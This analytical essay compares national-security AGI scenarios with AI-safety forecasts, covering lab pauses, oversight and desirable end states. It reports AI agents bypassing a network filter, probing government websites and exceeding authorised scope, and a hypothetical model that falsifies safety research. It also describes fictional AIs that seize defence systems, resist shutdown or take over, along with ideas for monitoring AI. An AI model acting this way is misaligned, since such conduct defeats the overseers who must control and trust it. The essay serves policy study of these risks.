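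Companies behave the same way throughout each scenario. The New '90s opens with American companies working closely with the government, and nobody at those companies faces a hard choice afterwards. In the AGI Coup, the companies' haste leaves AGI without adequate safeguards, but no manager considers slowing down. An official who wanted to prevent the coup could not tell from the scenario which company to call, or when. In the Coalition of Democracies, companies matter mainly as investors. If AGI earned too little, they might stop paying for it, and the government would have to spend much more.

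CNAS defines its four phases by which of the two countries has AGI or is close to it, so no phase begins or ends with a company's decision. However, CNAS's discussion paper *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that commercial incentives will affect how far the United States can limit misuse, keep AI systems controllable and stay ahead of its rivals. The two analyses would be more useful together, since a company's need for revenue could determine how long a country remains in a phase.

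RAND's published exercises also leave companies out of the decision-making. In the Robot Insurgency game, the players acted as the President's security committee. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues list officials and analysts among the players but no company staff. The players still found that they depended on companies. They would need the owners of affected networks to tell them what the AI was doing, and they might need laboratories to lend them experts, because most people with the right skills work there. In the Two Moonshots game, Predd and colleagues decided in advance that the American company would announce its AGI and ask for help.

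Girven lists technologists and industry leaders among the players in 52 runs of crisis games in RAND's wider programme. RAND could ask one of them to play the company's chief executive in Two Moonshots and give that player a private test result showing that the model fails at some of the work the company claims it can do. The organisers could then see whether the officials ask for the result and whether the executive shares it.

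### Five decisions inside OpenBrain

*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino on national security and frontier AI, says that real companies often keep their best models to themselves, as OpenBrain does. It warns that testing of these internal models is voluntary and uneven. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to evaluate models, but these seem to cover only models that a company plans to release.

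Secret models can mislead a government about the size of its lead. Rosen and Covino put China roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose officials arrive at seven months by comparing released models. If Chinese companies release everything they finish, but the best American model is secret and another six months ahead, the real lead is 13 months. A president who believed it was seven might refuse a five-month pause that would still leave the country eight months ahead. IFP adds that a company whose internal models are far enough ahead of its public ones could gain a dangerous advantage over everyone else, for example in hacking or persuasion.

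The share of computing power a company gives to safety affects how quickly it can investigate a warning. Suppose a proper study of a suspect model takes as much computing power as the whole company uses in three days. A safety team with 2 per cent of that power would need 150 days, while a team with 10 per cent would need 30. DeepCent is two months behind when OpenBrain's safety team raises the alarm about Agent-4, so only the team with 10 per cent could finish within OpenBrain's lead. Rosen and Covino want the White House to get companies to commit voluntarily to setting aside computing power for safety and security research. Extra computing power would help less if the team had too few people or did not know what to look for.

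Security scenarios pay more attention to the protection of model weights. Pavel and colleagues name theft as one possible route to the Wild Frontier scenario, and strict security at American laboratories as one possible reason for the long lead in the New '90s scenario. But security costs money and can slow researchers down, so a company may choose less of it than the country needs. Rosen and Covino say most frontier companies are still vulnerable to capable states and criminals. They propose a small trial of running models under much stricter protection, partly to find out what it would cost.

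The rule for halting a model can matter as much as the opinions of the people who apply it. Four of the ten members of OpenBrain's Oversight Committee voted to halt Agent-4 and lost. If four votes had been enough, the committee would have halted it. A government that wanted to influence the outcome might achieve more by changing the voting rule than by persuading members.

The committee exists only because a whistleblower leaked the safety team's memo to a newspaper. Beijing also learned from the leak that the Americans distrusted their best model. If the staff had been able to report safely to officials, Washington could have learned about the problem earlier and in private. IFP recommends that Congress pass laws to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents.

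### What happened at the companies in 2026

Companies and their employees made several decisions of this kind in 2026.

| Decision | Who made it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for the means to slow automated AI research | More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies | July, from their open letter |
| Pausing part of OpenAI's training for two weeks | OpenAI | 18 August, from the company |
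| Pausing Anthropic's higher-risk training for several weeks | Anthropic | 31 August, from the company |
| Pausing much of the work on OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | By 25 September, from the company |
| Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | 28 September, from a newspaper |

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

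A scenario about two states would show America pursuing AGI throughout August and leave out OpenAI's two-week pause. The omission would do little harm, because two weeks is only about 6 per cent of a lead of seven to eight months and OpenAI did not stop all its work. A four-month halt would have used up at least half the lead unless another American company kept going. Planners would want to know who could order such a halt and what would end it.

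Anthropic reported its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It stopped using some of its riskier training exercises and halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. If the two companies' pauses overlapped, two leading American laboratories were voluntarily holding back some of their training at the same time. A scenario that treats the United States as a single developer cannot represent this, or the possibility that one company pauses while another uses the time to overtake it.

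OpenAI's September pause was broader. After an agent got around a network filter during training on 20 September, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) linked the pause to that incident. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. A foreign government relying on the press would have known that OpenAI had paused this work but not exactly why. It would also have had to guess when the work would resume, because OpenAI said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

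OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Anyone who followed only released models would have seen no progress, although a newer model existed. A company can still use a shelved model for its own research, which is how Agent-4 becomes dangerous. The September pause might prevent this for a while, but outsiders would need to know what the company does with the model once the pause ends.

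Most security scenarios leave out the laboratories' employees. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down was a good response. IFP found some empirical support for the first claim but says the other two rest more on qualitative arguments, and it notes that the letter gives no specific justification for any of the three.

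The letter gave officials a warning without the evidence they would need to act on it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single whistleblower releases a memo about a particular model. IFP suggests tying any slowdown to thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Somebody would then have to determine whether a company had crossed one, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

These events are only moderate evidence that laboratory decisions change relations between states. Nobody has shown that any of the pauses affected Chinese policy. The pauses also count somewhat against *AI 2027*, because real companies stopped some of their work despite strong competition, while OpenBrain in the scenario votes to continue. But the 2026 pauses were partial, and most were short or of unknown length. Stopping for months with a rival close behind would be much harder.

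Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview had clearer effects. In the spring, the company disclosed that it had judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a public release. Rosen and Covino say the disclosure strengthened the case for government action, and the White House began weighing executive measures. The model also helped bring Washington and Beijing back to talks on AI. Both governments might have acted later if Anthropic had not disclosed the model's abilities.

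### The planners' reply

Even without access to the laboratories, security planners can treat a laboratory's decision as another uncertainty and write a version of the scenario for each plausible choice. Pavel and colleagues had no access to the Chinese leadership, but they described how it might react to falling behind. Inside knowledge still helps, because a RAND analyst does not know who at a company can stop a training run, and a wrong guess could mislead an official. Kokotajlo had an advantage here because he had worked at OpenAI.

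Governments can override companies. In the New '90s, Washington takes direct control of AI development, and in *AI 2027* the President takes computing power from OpenBrain's rivals. This is a good reason not to treat companies as sovereign, but a government can override only the decisions it knows about. Officials who first read about a shelved model in a newspaper have missed the chance to influence the tests or the decision. Even after a takeover, the company's staff would probably still be judging, for a while, whether a strange result meant that the model was misaligned.

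The planners' best answer is that some of them already want information from inside laboratories. In RAND's 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. They say monitoring by outsiders, based on indirect signs, would be far less reliable than the companies' own. To overcome the companies' reluctance to share results, they suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by the government. Rosen and Covino go further and want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models. They and IFP both recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year.

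The criticism therefore applies more to RAND's scenarios than to its advice. The kind of monitoring Sarma and colleagues propose would show how much of the research was being done by AI, but a government would also need to know who could stop that research and whether they had reason to.

### The New '90s with a laboratory decision added

The New '90s is a good scenario to rework because much of it depends on what companies tell the government. In it, RAND assumes successful alignment and an American lead of more than a year. Suppose the lead is 14 months, and the leading company has a model that meets RAND's definition of AGI and is due to deliver it to the armed forces in June. Suppose also that its closest American competitor is two months behind.

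In April, the company's safety team finds that the model has been falsifying some of its safety research. A full investigation would mean shutting the model down for five months. The team thinks a one-week fix has an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem. The government's contract requires the company to report thefts but not suspicious behaviour by a model, so officials will find out only if someone chooses to tell them.

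| What the company does | What happens next | American lead over China | Resulting RAND world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the model down and tells Washington | The investigation succeeds | 12 months, held by the competitor | The New '90s, up to five months late |
| Applies the quick fix in secret | The fix works | 14 months | The New '90s, on schedule |
| Applies the quick fix in secret | The fix fails | 14 months at first | Possibly the AGI Coup |
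| Applies the quick fix in secret | An engineer tells a newspaper | Uncertain | Possibly the Corked Bottle |

A failed fix would not be enough to cause the AGI Coup, which also requires AI systems that can cooperate and overthrow governments. But it would put a misaligned model into the armed forces while officials believed alignment had succeeded. The leak could frighten governments into a treaty, as a serious accident does in RAND's Corked Bottle, but it could come before anyone was hurt.

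The company and the country have different interests here. A five-month shutdown shortens America's lead by only two months, because the competitor, which is 12 months ahead of China, keeps working. But the company falls three months behind that competitor and might lose the contract. Its managers may therefore accept a 20 per cent chance of failure that the President would refuse. A scenario that gives only the national lead cannot show this conflict.

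It also changes what an official should do. In RAND's version, an official trying to keep the world on course for the New '90s would concentrate on export controls and protection against theft. In the reworked version, the official would also require companies to report suspicious behaviour in internal models, and promise that those that did would keep their contracts. Washington could hold the competitor back for the same five months if it had reason to fear the same problem there, though this would reduce the national lead to nine months.

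The size of the national lead still matters. If America were only four months ahead, stopping both companies for five months would put China one month ahead. A fully informed President might then also choose the quick fix, for the same reason OpenBrain's committee keeps Agent-4 running.

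## What each side counts as a good ending

A President who accepts a quick fix to stay ahead of China gives up some assurance of human control for national power. Whether that is reasonable depends on what he wants the world to look like after AGI, and the national-security and AI-safety communities want different outcomes.

### National power and human control

Relative power is the closest thing Pavel and colleagues have to a standard of success, though they do not claim that nothing else matters. They sort RAND's eight worlds by how that power shifts, write for officials who have to protect the United States and its allies, and call the Coalition of Democracies a positive outcome from an American perspective.

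By this standard, rough parity is a defeat. Suppose AGI raises the American economy from $30 trillion to $90 trillion and the Chinese economy from $20 trillion to $90 trillion. The United States loses its lead, so this outcome counts, like Cold War 2, as one that empowers America's adversaries. Americans would still be three times as rich as before, and many American voters would call the outcome a success.

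Pavel and colleagues also dislike Cold War 2 for reasons an AI-safety forecaster would share. Autonomous aircraft and submarines make an accidental war more likely, and hostility makes it hard to cooperate on safety. They suggest unofficial talks between experts and more openness about AGI development. If these measures worked, the world would be much safer, but it would still be classified the same way.

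The forecasters care first about whether humans keep control of AI, and then about which humans have it. In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, America's lead over China no longer matters once Agent-5 is in charge. In the Slowdown ending, people keep control, and much of the rest of the story is about the committee that controls the AI.

Stokes, in his report for CNAS, wants governments to manage the rivalry and does not aim for a final state. Success for him means competing without a war or an AI disaster.

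Neither community has rated the five end states in the table. The judgements apply RAND's measure of relative power and the forecasters' two concerns.

| End state | Judged by American power | Judged by human control and who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| American dominance with aligned AI | Success, as in the New '90s | Humans keep control, but the result depends on which humans |
| American dominance with misaligned AI | Looks like success until the AI takes power | Failure from the start |
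| Stable parity between America and China | A gain for China, as in Cold War 2 | Good if both countries' AI is aligned or under verified limits |
| A verified halt | No change, because AGI never arrives | Humans keep control for as long as the halt lasts |
| Aligned AI under a small unelected group | Success if the group is American and the state keeps its legitimacy | Humanity survives, but most people lose their say |

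The two sides' disagreement about misaligned AI is mainly about timing. In the Race ending, American economic growth and tax revenues are soaring in mid-2028, and the armed forces are getting extraordinary new weapons. An analyst measuring national power then could mistake this world for the New '90s, and would recognise the AGI Coup two years later, when it was too late to act. While American power is still rising, an official who uses RAND's measure therefore also needs a separate test of whether the AI is aligned.

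The two standards conflict on parity. The AI Futures Project's recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on a deal in which the United States and China advance at the same pace. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might agree because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. For the same reason, the deal would be an American loss by RAND's measure. To accept it, an American President would have to believe that protection from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was worth more than the lead.

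An outcome in which a small group controls aligned AI is harder to classify by national power. The New '90s assumes that AGI does not undermine the state's legitimacy. Executives who used AI to overthrow the government would violate that assumption, but a committee the President had lawfully appointed might not, even if nobody could ever vote it out.

### The Slowdown ending

Many things have to go right in the Slowdown ending besides the committee's vote. The heads of five rival American companies let the President shut down their AGI projects, accept token payments for their computing power and do not sue. A few powerful people fantasise about secretly making the AI loyal to themselves, but they hold back, partly because their allies might betray them. In February 2028, Safer-3 offers the President a choice between falling behind China, racing to crush it and making a deal. He chooses to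 race despite China's vague threats of nuclear war, which it does not carry out.

Human control is also less certain than the ending suggests. When Safer-4 arrives in April, opinions differ on whether it is aligned. It passes the tests, but AI systems wrote most of them.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not endorse many of the choices in this ending. They started it from roughly the same premises as the Race, so by the time anyone tries to slow down, OpenBrain has already built Agent-4 in secret and DeepCent is two months behind. The ending describes a rescue after years of bad decisions, and someone who wanted to recommend a policy would start earlier.

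The committee's power is the largest problem the ending leaves open. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, decide what the AI systems are for. They adopt some sensible rules. The full committee must approve changes to the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and every member can read the others' conversations with the models.

These rules protect the members from one another but do much less for everyone else, because none of them would stop a committee whose members all agreed. In a committee of 20, one honest member can block a power grab if approval has to be unanimous, but 11 members can rewrite the AI's goals if a majority is enough.

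In March 2028 the committee's members argue about whether politicians may use Safer-3 as a campaign adviser, and decide to give both major parties equal access. Some act on principle, but others fear that a whistleblower would expose them if they favoured one side. They also expect Congress, the courts and the public to object if the committee chose the next president. Outside institutions can evidently still influence the committee at that stage, but it is much less clear that they could after it had a superintelligence and millions of robots.

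The committee also discusses whose interests the AI should serve, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but it mostly avoids answering. A note to the Race ending borrows C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for people able to shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the Race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the Slowdown.

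In Alexander's own opinion, the likely outcomes in *AI 2027* are "oligarchy or extinction". Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the newer scenario, describe the endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. "Irreversible" goes a little too far, because the Slowdown leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power. But an ending that depends on 20 people choosing to give up power is a poor target for policy.

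People who rank human control of AI first can still disagree about how much concentration of power to accept for it. Suppose a government can back one AI project or several competing ones. The single project has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and, if it keeps control, a 50 per cent chance of leaving a small group permanently in charge. With several projects, those chances are 15 and 10 per cent.

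Suppose losing control counts as a harm of 1 and permanent oligarchy as a harm of *x*. The expected harm is then 0.10 + 0.45*x* with one project and 0.15 + 0.085*x* with several, so several projects are better if oligarchy is more than about a seventh as bad as losing control. Two people who both fear misaligned AI could therefore disagree about whether the President should have merged the companies.

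### The ending the forecasters recommend

The AI Futures Project considers Plan A plausible enough to aim for. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. Several companies continue to train models there, under a limit on capabilities that the two governments raise together.

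In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at about the level of the most gifted humans. They confine these systems and use them to work on alignment and other problems, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

Plan A answers the objection about concentrated power better than the Slowdown does, because no single company or government controls the leading AI. But around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to decide ordinary policy. Alexander reasons that with aligned AI, the main remaining danger comes from people who break the agreement, attempt a coup or start a war.

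The forecasters want people to keep power until they have good evidence about the AI's goals, and then to hand it over deliberately. RAND's classification has no obvious place for such a world. The United States and China are evenly matched, as in Cold War 2, but both have given up the ability to start a nuclear war.

A Semafor columnist wrote that Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The commenter argued that voters dislike AI companies, so a candidate who promised to nationalise them could beat more moderate rivals. If the commenter is right, attempting Plan A could produce the concentration of power it is meant to prevent.

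Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the best course even if the audience will probably not listen. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a standard for judging other proposals. It does not make the plan more likely to work, and a government would still need a fallback if China refused the deal.

### Whether a halt would be a success

In RAND's Corked Bottle, the treaty after an AI disaster brings little security. Inspection is patchy, so each country watches for indirect signs of cheating, such as a scientific breakthrough or unusually fast growth, and a country that made an honest discovery could look guilty. Pavel and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but always close to mutual destruction. The treaty still slows both countries down and keeps AGI away from criminals and terrorists, which avoids the Wild Frontier scenario.

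The MIRI writer who reviewed *AI 2027* considers a global moratorium the only approach likely to work. The writer thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet to AI or causing some other huge disaster. An old objection to pausing was that researchers could not learn to align advanced AI without building it. The writer thinks this objection no longer holds, because people now do useful alignment research on existing models.

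Pavel and colleagues and the MIRI writer agree that governments would cheat. The MIRI writer expects America and China to continue research in secret while appearing to cooperate. The two sides disagree about how harmful cheating would be. For someone who judges outcomes by national power, a secret project is dangerous as soon as it might give a rival an advantage. For someone who fears extinction, a slow secret project is much better than an open race, provided it stays well short of superintelligence. On the second view, a treaty is worth signing even if governments cheat on it, though it may not be worth keeping if suspicion is about to cause a nuclear war.

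The MIRI writer accepts that a long halt has other drawbacks, since people would have to deal with climate change and geopolitical instability without help from superintelligence.

Alexander thinks these drawbacks grow with time, and he gives several reasons to end a slowdown within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A government that hid those chips could eventually produce an intelligence explosion, though it might need more than a decade.

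Better technology makes hidden chips more dangerous. If training a dangerous system took all of today's AI chips, and the number needed halved every two years, 1.5 per cent of today's chips would be enough after about 12 years. Governments could lengthen this period by destroying chips or closing the factories that make them, but that would cost more and require even more trust, which might make the agreement harder to reach.

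People who support slowing down do not necessarily want a halt. The laboratory employees' letter proposes tools that a government could use for either a two-month or a 20-year pause (reported in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### AGI Rideout and a third standard

In their AGI Rideout strategy for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller judge success by whether the United States avoids disaster and keeps its options open, not by whether it wins the race. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want to avoid disrupting American technological progress.

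In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a separate RAND proposal, Mazarr explains in more detail how such an approach could work. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. He wants America to disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences and prepare society to function during disruption. Each government would promise not to attack the other's AI programme, and America would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

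Mazarr offers this as an alternative to the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. He doubts the threat is believable, because an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets and would not know when the critical moment had come.

By this third standard, a lasting tie with China can be a success. American dominance is unnecessary, and seeking it could be harmful if it frightened Beijing into war. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also want enough stability among competing powers to make their wider aims possible. So not all of RAND's researchers judge the future by whether America comes out ahead.

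Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence emerging in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, governments will have time to adapt, and no single advance will leave a rival helpless. But in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, defences that took years to build could become obsolete within months.

Resilience could also protect a misaligned AI. Data centres that are scattered, well defended and full of backups are hard for China to destroy, but they would be just as hard for Americans to switch off. Mazarr's programme does include work on alignment and control, but officials would still have to decide who could shut the system down, and protect the means of doing so from both China and the AI.

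Keeping options open also has a limit, because some options expire. If the US government waits until 2035 to decide whether it wants a halt, and a university computer can train a dangerous model by then, a halt will no longer be possible. A government that follows the Rideout strategy would need to know which options it is about to lose, and might have to restrict AI development to preserve one of them.

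### Whose interests the endings omit

Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China, but they have little influence in any of these endings. In the Slowdown, the Middle East, Africa and South America watch their "growing irrelevance in global affairs". Under Plan A, other countries get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but hardly any vote. Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. Stokes gives them slightly more weight, advising Washington to offer AI compatible with democracy and to avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' "sovereign choices".

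A Brazilian official might rank RAND's worlds differently from an American one. In the New '90s, Washington decides who may use the most advanced AGI, and Brazil has no other supplier. In Cold War 2, both powers want Brazil to adopt their systems, so it can bargain for a better price or for control over its own data. But it also risks becoming dependent on the supplier it chooses, and a war between the two powers could ruin it. An official who thought war unlikely could reasonably prefer Cold War 2, even though RAND counts it as an American loss.

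The American public also has little say in the Slowdown ending. By March 2028 it mostly wants AI development to stop, but the committee continues, and Safer-4 arrives a month later.

The AI systems might have interests of their own. The MIRI writer wonders how people concerned about AI welfare would feel about Safer-1, whose thoughts are constantly monitored. If Safer-1 can suffer, the monitoring that makes the Slowdown safe for humans could seriously wrong it. Plan A would confine far more systems, possibly billions, for years.

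## Why the two communities imagine AGI differently

Stokes, writing for CNAS, asks how AGI would change the rivalry between the United States and China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ask whether anyone would still control the AI. Such differences might come from the authors' training, their readers, the actors they follow through a story (their "unit of analysis") and their attitude to probability.

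| Explanation | National-security analysts | AI-safety forecasters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Strategy and history | Computing and forecasting | Authors from the same field write similar scenarios, whoever reads them |
| Audience | Officials who need options | A public that needs a warning | The same author writes differently for officials and for the public |
| Unit of analysis | The state | The AI system | Authors who follow states miss dangers that come from AI systems, and the reverse |
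| Attitude to probability | Planning without agreed odds | Stated odds that others can score | The groups disagree about dates and odds but may fear the same things |

The best-known texts, such as RAND's eight worlds and *AI 2027*, differ in all four ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations. Works that mix these features are a better test.

### A military scenario of AI takeover

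In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) tells a story that the training explanation would not predict. He is a combat veteran who runs an innovation group at US Space Command, and he wrote the article for Marine Corps University Press. The views in it are his own.

In his opening scenario, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering, and Washington takes control of the American systems. By 2030 the American AGI has produced nearly a century of progress in several fields. It asks for access to every defence system, insisting that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack, and on 27 May it takes total control of them. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI judges the threat almost certain and responds. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving humanity at a seventeenth-century level of development and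 neither country sure who won.

In the story, Western governments have ruled that no AGI may harm a human. The two systems do not harm people directly, but they destroy everything people depend on. An AI-safety researcher would recognise the problem of a system that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. A planner would want to know whether American leaders agreed to hand over the defence systems or the AGI took them, which Zweibelson leaves unclear.

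In the article's second and final scenario, AGI arrives in 2030. China threatens Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 per cent of Taiwanese stop wanting to resist. Most of those who still want to resist seem to make little use of computers or certain social media. Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war", in which the attacker breaks a society's shared sense of reality, so its people may never realise they have lost. Russia, falling behind, then detonates four nuclear devices in orbit. In October the United States and its NATO allies switch on an AGI defence network, and the leaders of 27 countries promise that humans will make the major decisions, but a week later the operators lose access to the network.

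Both stories include dates and describe people losing control of an AI system, even though Zweibelson is a military author writing for military leaders and policymakers. This counts against explaining the two communities' differences by training or audience. His advice is more typical of the national-security side, since he wants export controls, sanctions and secrecy to keep China from reaching AGI first or soon after the United States.

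Zweibelson argues that nuclear weapons do only what their designers built them to do, while AGI could change its own purpose. Most Western military thought treats war as a recurring tool of politics, but he thinks AGI could bring a last war, after which humans would have either no reason or no ability to fight. He calls this view "techno-eschatology". Jon Lindsay used the word "eschatology" to mock such ideas. Both men study war professionally, so their training can hardly explain their disagreement.

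The two communities might imagine AGI differently because of what they read. Zweibelson relies heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Aschenbrenner, and on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He also cites RAND's eight worlds and describes the AGI Coup as a weak version of phantasmal war.

### AI-safety researchers who write about states

Aschenbrenner used to work on safety at OpenAI, but he proposes a government-led project to build AGI and then superintelligence, and he wants democracies to win the race. His *Situational Awareness* still predicts, like *AI 2027*, that automated researchers will speed up progress after AGI, and Sarma and colleagues group the two texts together.

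Aschenbrenner argues that a national lead makes safety possible. In Zweibelson's summary, a lead of three to six months over China might be too short, while one or two years would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moments. Aschenbrenner also suggests using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. But he considers the greatest existential risk to be new means of mass death that AGI would help people develop, whereas *AI 2027* treats the AI's own goals as the greatest risk.

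*Superintelligence Strategy* is a similar case. Its co-author Hendrycks is a safety researcher, but the paper's proposed remedy is for states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Both works raise a problem for the unit-of-analysis explanation, because an author may choose the unit to fit the remedy they favor. Someone who fears an uncontrolled AI and thinks only governments can stop one has good reason to write about governments. Their focus on states would then result from their views rather than explain them.

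### The forum in the Capitol

On 18 September 2025, about 80 people met in the United States Capitol to discuss AGI. They included two members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. The Federation of American Scientists, which works on nuclear and other global risks, hosted the event with the Future of Life Institute, which paid for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises what the speakers said. One pictured AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would keep governments and armies in a permanent fog of war. A third defined AGI as a system that could "automate the process of automation". The second speaker's fear resembles Zweibelson's phantasmal war, and the third's definition is close to the process that drives the scenario in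 *AI 2027*.

The summary covers loss of control alongside biological weapons, military research and shifts in the balance of power. Several speakers warned that an AI system pursuing a goal in a competitive market might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped it succeed. Participants also doubted that governments were driving the race and thought competition among companies mattered more. They considered a secret state project modeled on the Manhattan Project infeasible and perhaps counterproductive.

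The forum gives some support to the idea that audience explains the difference. When people from both communities addressed the American government together, they produced a list of policy options but no date for AGI. The options include war games on loss of control, a way for companies to report incidents without fear of unclear or punitive responses, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants wanted "no-regrets" measures, as many of RAND's planners do.

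But the forum is weak evidence about the security community, since one of its hosts campaigns against superintelligence and probably attracted people who already took the danger seriously. Participants also met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell whether strategists or AI researchers raised loss of control.

Oliver Stephenson's background paper for the participants suggests a fifth explanation, which is that people hold different beliefs about the technology. A policymaker who thinks AGI is imminent may want something like nuclear strategy, in which states manage a race and put safety measures in place before AGI arrives. One who expects AI to spread like electricity will care more about regulating industries and retraining workers. On this view, a general and a programmer who both expect a fast takeoff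 should imagine AGI more similarly than two generals who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast.

### Contacts between the groups

The two communities have read and advised each other for some time. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* and interviewed mostly AI experts, while *AI 2027* uses RAND's security scale.

Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for his feedback on RAND's 2026 review. They also thank Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known model based on computing power; Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy slowly; and Richard Danzig, who wrote a 2011 CNAS report on prediction in national security. They note that most of the forecasting literature appears on blogs and forums rather than in academic journals, and they count its authors among "the deepest thinkers on these questions".

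AI companies have also sought the security community's views. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national-security leaders about how AI could affect deterrence, national resources and governments' ability to understand events. RAND, by contrast, had asked mostly AI experts about geopolitics.

These contacts are documented, but their effects mostly are not. An acknowledgement shows that Kokotajlo commented on the review, but not what he said, whether RAND changed anything, or whether he agrees with the result.

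Claims about motives are more speculative. RAND's researchers might leave out dates to protect their standing with officials. The forecasters might tell a frightening story because it attracts more readers than a table of probabilities, and a laboratory might stress the Chinese threat to win government support. None of the texts establishes any of these motives. Funding is easier to document. RAND paid for its review from operating income and philanthropic gifts. It says that its donors have no influence over findings, but this doesn't rule out their influence on which subjects researchers choose.

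Writers' stated reasons are better evidence, though people do not always know or admit why they write as they do. Sarma and colleagues cite Danzig's view that national-security planners often have to decide under deep uncertainty, so they should look for strategies that hold up across many outcomes. Danzig's view is a documented source of the security side's attitude to probability, and it predates the current debate about AGI.

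### How well the explanations fit

Training is least helpful in explaining writers such as Zweibelson, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks, whose work differs from what their backgrounds would suggest. The historian Niall Ferguson also gives the race between companies as much attention as the superpowers, on which he might have been expected to concentrate. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

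However, these authors are interesting because they are exceptions. Suppose 80 out of 100 strategists wrote mainly about states and 20 wrote mainly about AI systems, while the proportions were reversed among 100 AI researchers. Training would then strongly predict what an author wrote about, even though 40 authors did not fit the pattern. A few exceptions show that training does not determine what people write, but they do not show that it has little effect.

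The two communities' attitudes to probability best explain their differences over dates and odds, but explain little about which threat an author will put first. These attitudes do not seem to be fixed, because most of the security practitioners in IST's survey gave probabilities when asked.

An author's audience may explain their recommendations better than it explains their beliefs. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently. An author would sensibly give each of them different advice.

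A difference in the unit of analysis would explain what the texts leave out. RAND's scenarios rarely show a decision inside a company, and Taiwan's government makes no decisions in *AI 2027*. But this explanation risks being circular, since "RAND writes about states because its unit is the state" only restates the observation. It is useful if it also predicts something else, such as which policies an author will overlook.

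Beliefs about the technology explain Zweibelson's view well, because he expects superintelligence to follow AGI within perhaps a year. They explain Aschenbrenner's less well, because he also expects a fast takeoff yet puts more emphasis on beating China than *AI 2027* does. Most plausibly, several causes each explain a different part of the gap between the two communities.

### Whether the two sides are converging

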